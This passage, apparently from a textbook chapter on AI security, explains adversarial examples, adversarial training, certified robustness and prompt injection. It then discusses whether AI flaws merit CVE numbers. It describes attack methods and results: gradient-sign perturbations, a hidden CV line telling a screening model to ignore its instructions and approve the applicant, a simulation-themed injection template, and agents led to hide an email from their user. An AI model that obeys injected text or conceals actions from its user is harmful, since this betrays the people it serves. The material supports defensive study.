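Doubling the number of pixels doubles the shift, although no single pixel changes more than before. Models with more inputs often have smaller weights, which reduces the effect but does not necessarily cancel it. For example, with 4,000 pixels and weights of 0.05, the scores of ordinary pictures would vary about as much as before, but the attacker could shift them by 2.0.

Random changes mostly cancel out. If the attacker tossed a coin to decide whether to raise or lower each of the 1,000 pixels, the score would typically move by only about 0.03. A developer who tests the model with random noise may therefore miss the weakness that evasion exploits, which is sensitivity to small changes that all push the score the same way.

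In a neural network, the attacker cannot read the right direction for each pixel straight from the weights, but can calculate the slope of the loss for each number in the input, just as a training program does for each parameter. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method then moves every input number by ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f_θ(x), y))

They tried it on handwritten digits, changing each pixel by up to a quarter of its range, which left the digits readable. A logistic model trained to tell 3s from 7s misclassified 1.6 per cent of the original digits and 99 per cent of the altered ones. A neural network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4 per cent of the altered ones, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent.

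Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. That explanation is exact for the stop sign model but doubtful for deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced how networks respond as an image gradually turns into an adversarial example, and found that their response is less linear in that direction than in a random one. The method Goodfellow and colleagues proposed is still a quick way to find adversarial examples, even if their theory is incomplete.

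### Why one example fools several models

An attacker can calculate these slopes directly only with the model's parameters, which most companies keep secret. But an adversarial example made for one model often fools others too, a property called transfer.

The linear case shows how this can happen. Suppose another company trains its own stop sign model on similar pictures, and the attacker has never seen it. Its weights also have size 0.1, and 80 per cent of them have the same sign as the corresponding weights in the first model. The attacker's changes push the second model's score in the intended direction at 800 pixels and in the opposite direction at 200, so the score still moves by 0.6 in the intended direction.

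An attacker can develop an adversarial example on an open-weight model, or on a distilled copy of the target, and send the target only the finished version. Rate limits don't help much against this, because that last step takes only one query.

### Fragile features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) offers a different explanation, which also covers transfer. Training favours any pattern that helps to predict the label, whether or not people can see it. A photograph of a dog shows ears and a tail, but it may also contain faint patterns that are more common in photographs of dogs than of cats, and nothing in training makes a model favour the ears over those patterns.

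They define a feature as any function g that turns an input into a number. With labels written as +1 and −1, a feature is useful if y·g(x) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every input:

E[min over δ of y·g(x + δ)] > 0

A fragile, or "non-robust", feature does predict the label, but it stops doing so when someone interferes with it.

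Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as dogs, ships and trucks. They altered each training picture slightly so that an ordinary model misclassified it, and changed its label to match the model's wrong answer. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". To a person, the whole dataset looked mislabelled. They then trained a new model on it and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

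With randomly chosen false classes, the new model classified 63.3 per cent of the ordinary photographs correctly. Guessing would score 10 per cent, and a model trained on the original data scored 95.3 per cent. The new model could have learned this only from the tiny alterations, so these must contain patterns that also occur in real photographs.

The researcher Gabriel Goh objected that the alterations may also leak small traces of the visible features, and found that this could account for a little of the accuracy. A second version of the experiment addresses most of this objection. It labelled every dog as the same false class, so anything the model learned from visible dog features would lead it to the wrong answer on the test. The model still scored 43.7 per cent.

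The fragile features also help explain transfer, because models trained on similar data are likely to learn the same ones. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on the relabelled pictures. The types that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for the original model.

Other objections are harder to answer. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer and from which a new model learns nothing useful, so fragile features cannot explain every case, as Ilyas and colleagues accept. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", or blind spots in one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes whether the fragile patterns should be called features at all. It argues that if they were as useful as ordinary features, a model should be able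 to learn good general representations of images from them alone.

The relabelling experiment is convincing evidence that some adversarial examples exploit patterns that help the model. For those, the comparison with the clinics' server fails. The server gained nothing from lacking a length check, and the clinics lost nothing when the patch added one. But a developer who stops a model from using fragile features removes some of what made it accurate. Wang (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* by examining the last step of a classifier, where the sensitivity that separates similar classes also makes the classifier vulnerable to small alterations.

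A model can, in principle, avoid this trade-off. Ilyas and colleagues describe an artificial problem in which a model could be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but ordinary training produces an accurate, fragile model instead.

### Adversarial training

The most widely studied defence is to train the model on adversarial examples. Adversarial training looks for parameters that keep the average loss small even after an attacker has done their worst to each example:

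min over θ of (1/n) Σ [ max over δ of ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ) ], with every |δⱼ| ≤ ε

This is called a min-max problem, because the developer tries to minimize the loss that the attacker tries to maximize. The attacker's best change to the input depends on the model's parameters, so the training program has to attack the model again whenever they are updated. Nobody can solve the attacker's problem exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it by changing the input in several small steps that increase the loss, and trimming any change that exceeds ε. With the usual ten steps, each round of training takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

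Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried a simple version of adversarial training on handwritten digits. Their network's error rate on adversarial examples fell from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent, and it also became slightly more accurate on unaltered digits. Networks that classify photographs have proved much harder to defend.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, scores defended models on CIFAR-10 with a standard set of four attacks. The attacks may change each colour value in a picture by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255, or about 3 per cent. The table gives the share of pictures that each of three models on the leaderboard labels correctly.

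| Model | Unaltered pictures | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no defence | 94.78% | 0% |
| Top of the leaderboard, adversarially trained | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Trained so that its robustness can be proved | 44.73% | 32.64%, of which 32.24% has a proof |

The top model on the leaderboard, by Bartoldson and colleagues, scores much higher under attack than a well-known adversarially trained model from 2018, which scores 44.04 per cent. The leaderboard has no entries dated after 2024, so there may be better models that nobody has submitted.

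The table understates the accuracy lost to robustness, because its undefended model is an old one. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compares the leaderboard's models with the best ordinary classifiers, which get 99.5 per cent of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures right. The top robust model makes more than twelve times as many mistakes. The 98 defended models score on average 12 percentage points lower than the best ordinary classifiers. Some of that gap comes from their designs, but they are also 7.6 points behind ordinary models of the same or a similar design.

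A score of 73.71 per cent also means less against an attacker than it would in a test of reliability. An attacker who has a copy of the model can find out which pictures are in the remaining quarter and use those, instead of choosing pictures at random.

Scores under attack are upper limits, because a better attack can only lower them. Several published defences score close to zero on RobustBench, and a model that once appeared to beat the current leader dropped below it when researchers tailored an attack to that model's design.

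Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best model on 300 million synthetic pictures and estimated what more data and computing power could achieve. They predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90 per cent. In a small study using altered pictures that had fooled the model, human accuracy also seemed to level off near 90 per cent, because some of the changes had made the original label wrong. If a picture of a horse no longer looks like a horse after the attack, the benchmark may count a sensible answer as an error, which is another example of the missing specification problem. Even matching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations with current methods, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024.

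### Guarantees within a radius

Testing can only show that known attacks fail. Certified robustness is a proof that no attack of a given size can succeed on a particular input. A model is certified at x with radius r if

f_θ(x + δ) = f_θ(x) for every δ of size at most r

No permitted change can move the stop sign model's score by more than 1.0, which proves that a picture with a score of 1.5 will keep its label under any such change. The picture's radius is 1.5 / (0.1 × 1,000) = 0.015 per pixel.

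For a neural network, a program can calculate the range of values that each unit in the first layer could take under any permitted change, then use those ranges to calculate the next layer's, and so on to the output. If the correct label scores highest across the whole final range, the picture is certified. The ranges tend to widen at every layer until they are too wide to certify anything. Developers can train a network to keep them narrow, but this lowers accuracy a lot, as the last row of the table shows.

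Another method, randomised smoothing, runs the model on many noisy copies of the input and takes the most common answer, much like the averaging that can neutralise some backdoors. If at least a share p of all possible noisy copies would get the same label, the certified radius is

r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ = 0.25 and p = 99 per cent, r is about 0.58. This radius limits the total change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squares. Spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 picture, it allows less than 3 steps out of 255 for each. The program has to estimate p from a sample, so the guarantee comes with a small chance of error.

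A certificate is the closest thing in this field to the clinics' patch, because it covers every attack of a stated kind, including those not yet invented. However, a certificate for changes of up to 8 steps per colour value does not cover changes of 9 steps, or a sticker that changes a few pixels completely. It also guarantees only that the label will stay the same, not that the label was right to begin with.

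The radius is harder to choose for text. Adding the word "not" to a contract is a tiny edit that should change a model's answer, while paraphrasing the whole contract should leave the answer the same. Many people who attack language models also don't try to keep their changes small.

### Why a database fix does not work for a language model

In a prompt injection attack, the attacker puts instructions into text that a language model reads, so that the model follows them. In the direct form, the attacker types the instructions as a user. In the indirect form, the attacker leaves them in an email, web page or file that somebody else's AI system may read. For example, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the EchoLeak attack of 2025 could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without its user doing anything.

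Programmers who hear about prompt injection often think of SQL injection, which they know how to prevent. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against the comparison in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article by David C, one of its technical directors.

Suppose the dental clinics have a web page where staff search for patients by surname. A careless programmer pastes whatever they type into a database command:

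SELECT * FROM patients WHERE surname = 'Jones'

If somebody types `' OR '1'='1` instead of a name, the end of the command becomes `surname = '' OR '1'='1'`. Since 1 always equals 1, the condition is true for every record, and the database returns all 200,000.

Parameterised queries prevent this attack. The program sends the command with a blank in it, such as `surname = ?`, and the database parses the command before filling in the blank. The database then searches for a patient whose surname is that same text. No surname can turn into a command, and a programmer can see this from the code without testing any surnames.

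David C's example of prompt injection is a system that screens job applications. The developer's instruction asks whether a CV meets the requirements, and the system adds the candidate's CV below it. One candidate has hidden a line in the CV that tells the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application. The model receives everything as one stream of tokens and calculates

p(next token | all the tokens so far)

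Unlike a database, which has separate places for commands and data, a language model receives the instruction and the CV as a single stream of tokens. Nothing in the model's calculation gives the CV's tokens a lower status than the instruction's.

Developers try to create a boundary by putting markers around outside text and training models to give priority to the developer's instructions. But the markers are also tokens, and the model learns to respect them from examples. The result is a learned tendency, which nobody can inspect the way a programmer can inspect a parameterised query.

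Current models have no enforced boundary, so total prevention is unlikely. David C presents this conclusion as a strong possibility, not a theorem. The argument is sound, but it doesn't establish how often the learned boundary fails. If the boundary failed once in a trillion attempts, few people would care that it was learned rather than enforced.

### How often injections succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the largest public test of indirect prompt injection so far, a competition run with several AI companies and with government institutes in the UK and the US. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models acting as agents, which could use tools, edit code or operate a computer. An attempt succeeded only if the agent carried out a specified harmful action and, in nearly all the scenarios,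 also gave the user no sign of it. In one scenario, the attacker had to get an agent that was checking a user's inbox to mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 per cent of attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants eventually succeeded against Gemini in all 37 scored scenarios and against Claude in 13. The developer's training methods seemed to matter more than a model's capability, and more capable models were not reliably safer.

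The attackers could read the conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers would usually lack this information, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as upper limits for single-turn attacks. However, the rates are averages, and everyone's failed experiments, including those of beginners, lower them.

Injections transfer between models, as adversarial images do, but unevenly. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model, also worked on each of the others 44 to 81 per cent of the time, so an attacker who gets past it has a good chance against the rest. Attacks that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Claude. One template, which told the model it was inside a simulation with a control panel, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models, with only small changes in wording.

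Attackers are also more likely to succeed if they can keep trying. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's February 2026 figures for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and attackers had succeeded in 78.6 per cent of cases by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the figure after 200 attempts was 57.1 per cent. If every attempt had had the same, independent chance of success, eight would have been enough to reach 78.6 per cent. Some cases must therefore resist almost every attempt while others fail quickly, so an attacker who can look for the weak ones will do better than the average.

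In a coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts. But *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) found that two other models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were more vulnerable when coding than when using a web browser. None of 140 multi-step attacks worked in the browser, while up to 100 per cent of attacks worked on a test for coding agents. The successful attacks hid instructions in "skills", which are files that tell an agent how to do a task. Saban's explanation is that developers have trained their models hardest against browser attacks, which are widely studied. It is risky to apply a success rate beyond the model, setting and attackers for which it was measured.

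Newer models do better on the known tests. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a benchmark from Gray Swan, the company that hosted the competition. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reported that the company's latest models had saturated the common robustness tests, and described an automated attacker trained by the company to find harder ones. In October, according to Cross, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99 per cent of direct injections and 97.13 per cent of indirect ones, which means that about one in 35 indirect injections succeeded. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, claims successful attacks on the leading models of every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon.

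Companies also sell separate defences, such as programs that scan text for injected instructions. Dziemian and colleagues note that newer attacks have got past defences with a reported attack success rate of zero. David C is particularly wary of filters that block known phrases, because an instruction can be reworded in endless ways, and advises buyers to distrust any product advertised as stopping prompt injection completely.

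### The confusable deputy

David C suggests that engineers should think of a different old problem, the confused deputy. This is a program that has more authority than the person it serves, who tricks it into misusing that authority. In the classic case, a compiler had permission to write to a company's billing file. A user without that permission asked the compiler to save some output under the billing file's name, and it overwrote the bills.

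Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy by making it check each request against the requester's authority. A language model often cannot identify who made a request, because text from the user and text from third parties arrive in the same stream. David C therefore calls the model "inherently confusable". Engineers should assume that an attacker will sometimes control the model's output, and consider what that output could cause.

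A model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading, according to a simple rule that David C takes from a discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. While the clinics' assistant reads an email from a member of the public, it may do only what a member of the public could do, such as ask for an appointment. It can't open patient records, however persuasive the email is. The rule is easy to enforce with ordinary access controls, but it rules out some of the most useful tasks, such as answering a patient's question by looking at their file, unless the system has confirmed who sent the email.

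Researchers have also developed finer designs. David C points to a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich that separates planning from reading. Suppose the clinics' manager asks an assistant to pay a supplier's latest invoice.

1. One model sees only the manager's request and writes a plan: find the invoice, read the amount and the account number, make the payment.
2. A second model reads the invoice. It has no tools, and can only return the two values.
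3. An ordinary program carries out the plan, keeps track of where each value came from, and checks a set of rules before each action.

If the invoice contains a hidden instruction to email the patient list to a stranger, the instruction has no effect, because the plan has no step for sending email and the model that reads the invoice cannot send any. This is true however the instruction is worded, and a programmer can confirm it by reading the code.

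The design is close to a parameterised query. The system fixes the plan before any outside text arrives, and that text can only supply values within it. The NCSC is right that this separation between instructions and data doesn't exist inside a language model, but engineers can build it around one. The weakness remains because the second model is still just as easy to fool, but the design removes a particular vulnerability, the route from outside text to an action the user didn't request.

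The blanks are still a problem because the hidden text could make the second model return the attacker's account number. The program would then carry out the plan as intended, but send the payment to the attacker. The clinics can add rules that restrict payments to account numbers already on file and limit the amount, but somebody has to think of a rule for each such danger.

Some tasks are also hard to plan in advance. If a programmer asks an agent to install a package by following its instructions, the agent has to follow commands in a file that a stranger wrote. Separating instructions from data doesn't help here, because the user wants the file to be both. The skills in Saban's test were likewise instructions that agents are supposed to follow.

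Agents that operate a computer through its screen have a similar difficulty, because they normally choose each click after seeing the result of the last one. A 2026 design by Foerster and colleagues has a model write the whole plan, including alternative branches, before any model looks at the screen. A malicious web page cannot add a step to such a plan, but it may still steer the agent into the wrong branch.

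### Which controls remove a vulnerability

The controls in this section differ in whether they prevent an attack completely, make it less likely to succeed, or reduce the damage when it does.

| Control | Effect | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Certified robustness | Removes the vulnerability for certified inputs, within the radius | Make larger or different changes |
| Adversarial training | Makes evasion harder | Find the inputs on which it still works |
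| Training against injection, markers, detectors | Makes injection less likely to succeed | Keep trying, or reword the attack |
| Removing a tool or permission | Removes the route to that action | Misuse whatever the model can still do |
| Fixed plans, with rules in ordinary code | Removes the route to actions outside the plan | Supply false values, or steer between permitted steps |
| Spending limits, isolation, logging, human approval | Limits the harm | Cause damage within the limits, or before anyone notices |

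Human approval offers less protection than it appears to. It works well for a few important actions that a person can judge on sight, such as a payment to an unfamiliar account, but badly when the person relies on the agent's own summary, because the attacks that Dziemian and colleagues collected were meant to leave that summary looking normal. The full record of the agent's actions would often reveal the attack, but it may be too long for anyone to read.

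Logs are more useful if a program watches them. David C points out that attackers usually need several tries to get an injection right, so a run of failed tool calls may be an early warning. This only helps if the attacker has to practise on the real system rather than on a similar model of their own.

As with backdoors, limiting what an agent can do does little to protect a user who simply believes what the model writes. If the clinics could not accept that risk, David C would advise them to use something other than a language model.

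## Whether a flaw in a model counts as a vulnerability

Security specialists disagree about which flaws in AI systems are vulnerabilities, and many of the lists they work from name attacks rather than vulnerabilities. When the maker of the clinics' database software found the missing length check, it published a CVE entry, so administrators could look up whether their servers had the same flaw. But someone who finds that a language model follows instructions hidden in an email may not get a CVE number.

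### Attacks listed as vulnerabilities

Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to withstand attempts by outsiders to exploit their vulnerabilities. Under "AI specific vulnerabilities", it lists data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. Only "model flaws" could be vulnerabilities in the ordinary sense, and the Act does not define that phrase.

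The Act's wording is defensible because it treats measures against these attacks as a way of dealing with the vulnerabilities, but it leaves developers unsure what they have to achieve. Suppose a company's image classifier is sensitive to tiny changes in an image. The company could retrain the classifier to be less sensitive, or leave it unchanged and add a program to detect altered images. Either might be enough, because the Act mentions preventing, detecting and responding to attacks "where appropriate".

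Under the Act's original timetable, this duty would apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and a year later to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

The CWE list should be clearer, since its purpose is to name weaknesses. Version 4.20, from April 2026, has four entries in the category MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology*:

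- inadequate detection or handling of adversarial changes to inputs (CWE-1039)
- improper validation of a generative model's output (CWE-1426)
- improper neutralisation of input used in prompts (CWE-1427)
- insecure settings for running a generative model (CWE-1434)

All four describe something a product's builders did badly or left out. None covers poisoned data, backdoors or model extraction. MITRE says in a note to the category that common AI attacks are still difficult to distinguish from the weaknesses behind them, partly because most research has been about the attacks. It also says that many reported AI vulnerabilities come from weaknesses found in most kinds of software.

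According to the same note, most CWE entries describe insecure behaviour, whether it comes from code, configuration or data. A flaw in learned behaviour can therefore be a weakness even if nobody can point to a faulty line of code.

The table separates the parts for five familiar terms, using examples from earlier sections.

| Term | Weakness | Vulnerability in one system | Attack | Consequence |
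|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Models learn from whatever is in their data | A developer's filters let through comments that anyone can post | Posting poisoned comments on many websites | The model learns a backdoor or performs worse |
| Backdoor | A network can contain behaviour that ordinary tests miss | This model runs a stranger's program when it sees a certain file path | Getting that file path into a request | The attacker controls the computer |
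| Evasion | Many small changes can add up to a different answer | This stop sign model changes its answer when each pixel changes by 0.01 | Altering a picture of a stop sign | The car does not stop |
| Extraction | Outputs carry information about parameters | This API returns probabilities and lets customers adjust token scores | Sending chosen queries and solving for the final layer | A stranger has part of the model |
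| Prompt injection | Instructions and data reach the model in one stream | This assistant reads outside email and can send data out | Hiding instructions in an email | Private files leak |

Poisoning and backdoors take up two rows because the consequence of poisoning is the vulnerability that a backdoor attack exploits. The weaknesses are present in nearly every learned system, whereas the vulnerabilities depend on the particular product and what its owner lets it do. People who argue over whether prompt injection "is a vulnerability" are often referring to different columns of the table.

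### How a flaw gets a CVE number

More than a hundred organisations, called "numbering authorities", can issue CVE numbers, and many of them are companies that number the flaws in their own products. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), a vulnerability is an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also covers, more broadly, any conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of an "explicit or implicit security policy".

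If an outside researcher had found the clinics' missing length check, they would ask the software's maker for a number, because the authority closest to the product gets the first chance to decide whether a flaw is a vulnerability. If the flaw is already public and the maker refuses, or does not answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation decides instead and can direct another authority to number it. The published record must identify at least one affected product and the type of vulnerability, describe the problem, and link to a public source about it.

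A flaw counts as a vulnerability only if it violates a security property of an identifiable product and an authority is responsible for that product. The maker doesn't have to agree, and a fix doesn't have to exist. An open-weight model with a name and a version number qualifies as a product. Showing that a flaw violates a security property is harder, because few developers have written down what their models must never do.

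Several of the rules affect AI systems directly:

- An authority may not accept or reject a flaw solely because the product uses AI.
- Getting past a detector is not normally a vulnerability, unless the product claims to detect that specific pattern. A reworded injection that slips through a general filter would usually get no number.
- Flooding a service is not a vulnerability, but a lack of common defences against flooding may be one. By this rule, someone who exhausts a language model with requests for long answers may have exploited a vulnerability if the operator set no limits at all.
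- A product that somebody has modified to make it malicious, for example by adding a backdoor, may count as vulnerable.
- An authority that still cannot decide after an honest effort should issue the number.

The last rule favours inclusion, but the words "may" and "should" leave a lot to each authority's judgement. Two authorities can therefore reach opposite decisions about the same AI flaw without either breaking the rules.

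### Numbering an algorithm

In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) asked what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE numbers. The question was practical because they worked at Carnegie Mellon University, whose CERT Coordination Center issues CVE numbers and had recently published a warning that classifiers trained by gradient descent can be made to misclassify inputs. The warning had a number in the center's own series but no CVE number.

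They first considered giving gradient descent itself a CVE number under the rules then in force. One difficulty was that researchers have written papers about gradient descent, but nobody maintains it. The cryptographic algorithm MD5 has a CVE number for its weakness, but an internet standards body published MD5 and can be treated as its vendor.

Spring and colleagues also needed a security policy for the flaw to violate, and suggested that an acceptable error rate could serve as one. If a car maker tolerates one misread sign in a thousand, and an attacker can cause a misreading whenever they like, the attacker has broken the policy. They admitted that security analysts find policies based on probabilities hard to reason about.

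The next question was whether the flaw should have one number or thousands. Under a rule still in the current version, faulty products that share a design each get their own number if the design can be used securely, and all share one number if it cannot. Programmers can handle the rounding errors of computer arithmetic safely, so each program that mishandles them gets its own number. Nobody knew a secure way to train a classifier by gradient descent, so a single number would have covered every product containing a classifier trained that way.

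Spring and colleagues concluded that the flaw seemed to qualify for a CVE number under a literal reading of the rules. Several of the authors and CERT analysts still thought it belonged on a list of weaknesses instead. Their reasons included the missing owner and the fact that some models never receive input from an attacker. They also worried about organisations whose policies require them to promptly fix every vulnerability with a CVE number, because this one had no fix. The paper makes no final recommendation.

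The analysts had the better argument. Almost every neural network is sensitive to small changes, so a number assigned to that sensitivity can't help a buyer choose between two networks. The number might not have reached the right people either. Security teams find vulnerable software mainly with scanners that look up each product's version, and no scanner could identify which products contained a model trained this way, because suppliers seldom disclose it.

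### Numbering a trained model

The second thought experiment gave CVE numbers to trained models. Researchers had designed a T-shirt pattern that hid its wearer from two widely used programs for detecting people and objects in pictures. Spring and colleagues imagined an entry for this case and called it "CVE-tee".

This entry would be much more useful. The model files have names and versions, and one had been available online since 2016. A security team could check whether its cameras used one of them. If so, it could require everyone on the site to wear a uniform, for instance, or switch to infrared cameras, since a heat pattern is harder to make than a printed shirt.

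The main drawback is the number of entries. As far as Spring and colleagues knew, every trained model was vulnerable to an attacker who understood its defences, so every release would come with an open CVE number. They thought this was not necessarily bad, because it would warn people to be careful, and they expected no more than several hundred entries a year, compared with about 20,000 for all software in 2019. That estimate is out of date, because Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, passed a million models in 2024. Many of those models are variants of one another and may share a flaw. Researchers might also stop publishing their models if they thought a CVE number reflected badly on them.

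A real entry, CVE-2019-8760, comes close to the second thought experiment. It concerns Face ID, which unlocks an iPhone when it recognises the owner. A three-dimensional model made to look like the owner could unlock the phone, and Apple fixed this by "improving Face ID machine learning models". The flaw was in Face ID's learned behaviour, but it fitted the catalogue well because Face ID has an obvious security policy: only the owner may unlock the phone. A model that sorts holiday photographs has no such policy, even if it is equally easy to fool.

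### NVIDIA's case against numbering models

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that vulnerabilities are nearly always in the software around a model, either the framework that loads and runs it or the application built on it. NVIDIA compares the model to a database during SQL injection. The database runs the commands it receives, as designed, and the fault lies with the application that let an attacker write them.

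NVIDIA would ask whether a model failed at its intended function in a way that violated a security property, and whether the problem is unique to that model, so that a CVE number would help users find and fix it. For almost every known attack, NVIDIA answers no to both. Extraction attacks succeed because a service allows unlimited queries or returns too much detail. Evasion attacks succeed because an application fails to detect or limit hostile inputs. If a model file runs malicious code when someone opens it, the fault is in the file format or the framework, as it was with CVE-2025-32434.

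The argument works well when the surrounding software can remove the vulnerability. An early CVE entry for a machine learning problem, CVE-2019-20634, concerned Proofpoint's email filter, which wrote its scores into message headers. Attackers could collect the scores, train a copy of the filter and practise on the copy. Because the scores leaked through the product's headers, the CVE number belongs to the product on NVIDIA's view too.

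NVIDIA's argument works less well for memorised data. NVIDIA says that a model is behaving as expected when it reveals training records, and that measures such as differential privacy belong at the system level. But developers apply differential privacy during training, so an application cannot add it afterwards. Someone who downloads an open-weight model containing patients' records can also read them without going through an application, and the only complete remedy is a different model file.

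NVIDIA's description of the catalogue is also narrower than the rules. NVIDIA says that CVE numbers exist to track "discrete, fixable weaknesses", but under the rules authorities should issue a number whether or not a fix is available. The rules also provide for flaws that many products share.

NVIDIA makes one exception, for models deliberately backdoored by poisoning their training data. The poisoned weights are a particular file and the hidden behaviour is reproducible, so a CVE number could identify the file that users should stop using. Even then, NVIDIA thinks checking where a model came from is often better. The exception is sensible, but it should not depend on intent. If a model trained without malice ran a stranger's commands whenever its input contained some accidental trigger, its users would need the same warning.

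NVIDIA has an interest in the outcome because it publishes models, and under its proposal it would rarely have to issue CVE entries for them. However, it also makes software for running models, including Triton Inference Server, and the proposal would leave it responsible for flaws in that software.

### The case for recording more

A flaw without a CVE number is easy to ignore. The US government's National Vulnerability Database accepts only flaws that have one, and Spring and colleagues explain that when American civilian agencies are told to patch all "known" vulnerabilities, they usually take this to mean those in the database. Keller, in *No CVE, no problem*, an article for the security company Zafran, writes that without CVE numbers, reports are scattered across blogs and advisories, suppliers give the same problem different names, and scanners have nothing definite to look for.

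People who want better records disagree about where to keep them. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) argues that CVE and CWE were designed for static flaws in code, and calls for a global database of AI vulnerabilities. In *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI*, Palo Alto Networks wants new standards for AI vulnerabilities to become part of established frameworks such as the CVE Program. A separate database could accept flaws that don't fit the CVE definition well, but nobody would be obliged to act on its entries, and security teams would have one more place to check. Palo Alto Networks and Zafran sell security products, so they too have an interest in the answer.

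The CVE Program has moved cautiously on AI. Its rules have been technology-neutral since 2024, according to the program's *CVE CNA Workshop Session Summaries 2024* (2024), and it formed an AI working group in August of that year. When the group surveyed its members on which AI cases should get a CVE number, the answers were "surprisingly mixed", according to the CVE Board's January minutes (2025). The members were specialists who knew the rules, so ignorance is unlikely to explain their disagreement.

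On 18 February 2025 the CVE Program (2025) published the group's guidance on numbering AI-related vulnerabilities, which interprets the existing rules and does not replace them. According to Keller, the group concluded early on that an injection that only gets past a detector should generally not get a number, while one that exposes personal data or hidden functions can. This test is workable because it depends on the harm to the product's users, whatever the model did to cause it.

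In March the group was still discussing harder cases, including backdoored models and "model scheming" or unintended behaviour, according to the CVE Board. By October it had drafted a playbook for companies that release products containing AI. The Board recorded the group's view that most issues arise in applications of AI models, not in the models themselves. This is close to NVIDIA's position, although the rules still allow a model to be the affected product.

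OpenAI, which is a numbering authority for its own products, draws the line more firmly. Under its November policy (OpenAI, 2025), jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules), hallucinations and other problems with a model's behaviour do not get CVE numbers, and researchers should report them through other channels. The company generally assigns numbers to flaws in software it distributes, but not to flaws on its own servers. This distinction makes sense for customers who need to know what to update, but it also means the public catalogue will contain little about the models that most people use.

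### What the catalogue contains

Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, counted the AI entries among about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. He built a system of AI agents in which one part proposes a classification and another criticises it. The system classified each record as unrelated to AI, an ordinary vulnerability in the AI supply chain, or "adversarial AI", which covers attacks on the learned system itself. It then matched the adversarial entries to NIST's taxonomy of attacks.

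| Category | Share of records | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to AI | 98.43% | 126,000 |
| AI supply chain | 1.05% | 1,340 |
| Adversarial AI | 0.52% | 670 |

Two thirds of the AI-related records describe ordinary bugs in the software used to build or run AI, which agrees with what Foundjem and colleagues found in code repositories. Entries with adversarial implications have become more common since 2024. Several types of attack in NIST's taxonomy are underrepresented, and Maugeri calls for more research and more detailed reports on them.

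The count of 670 is sensitive to small errors because AI entries are rare. If the agents had wrongly labelled one in 200 of the unrelated records as adversarial, they would have produced 630 false entries. The records are often only a few sentences long, which makes them hard for anyone to classify. Maugeri recommends adding the full advisories and using more advanced language models.

Other people have counted far fewer. In early 2024, *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) reported that MITRE recognised two machine learning CVEs. Partway through 2025, the security company Fluency Security (2025) counted 13 confirmed AI-related CVEs, three of which involved prompt injection. Such large differences must come mostly from what people choose to call an AI vulnerability.

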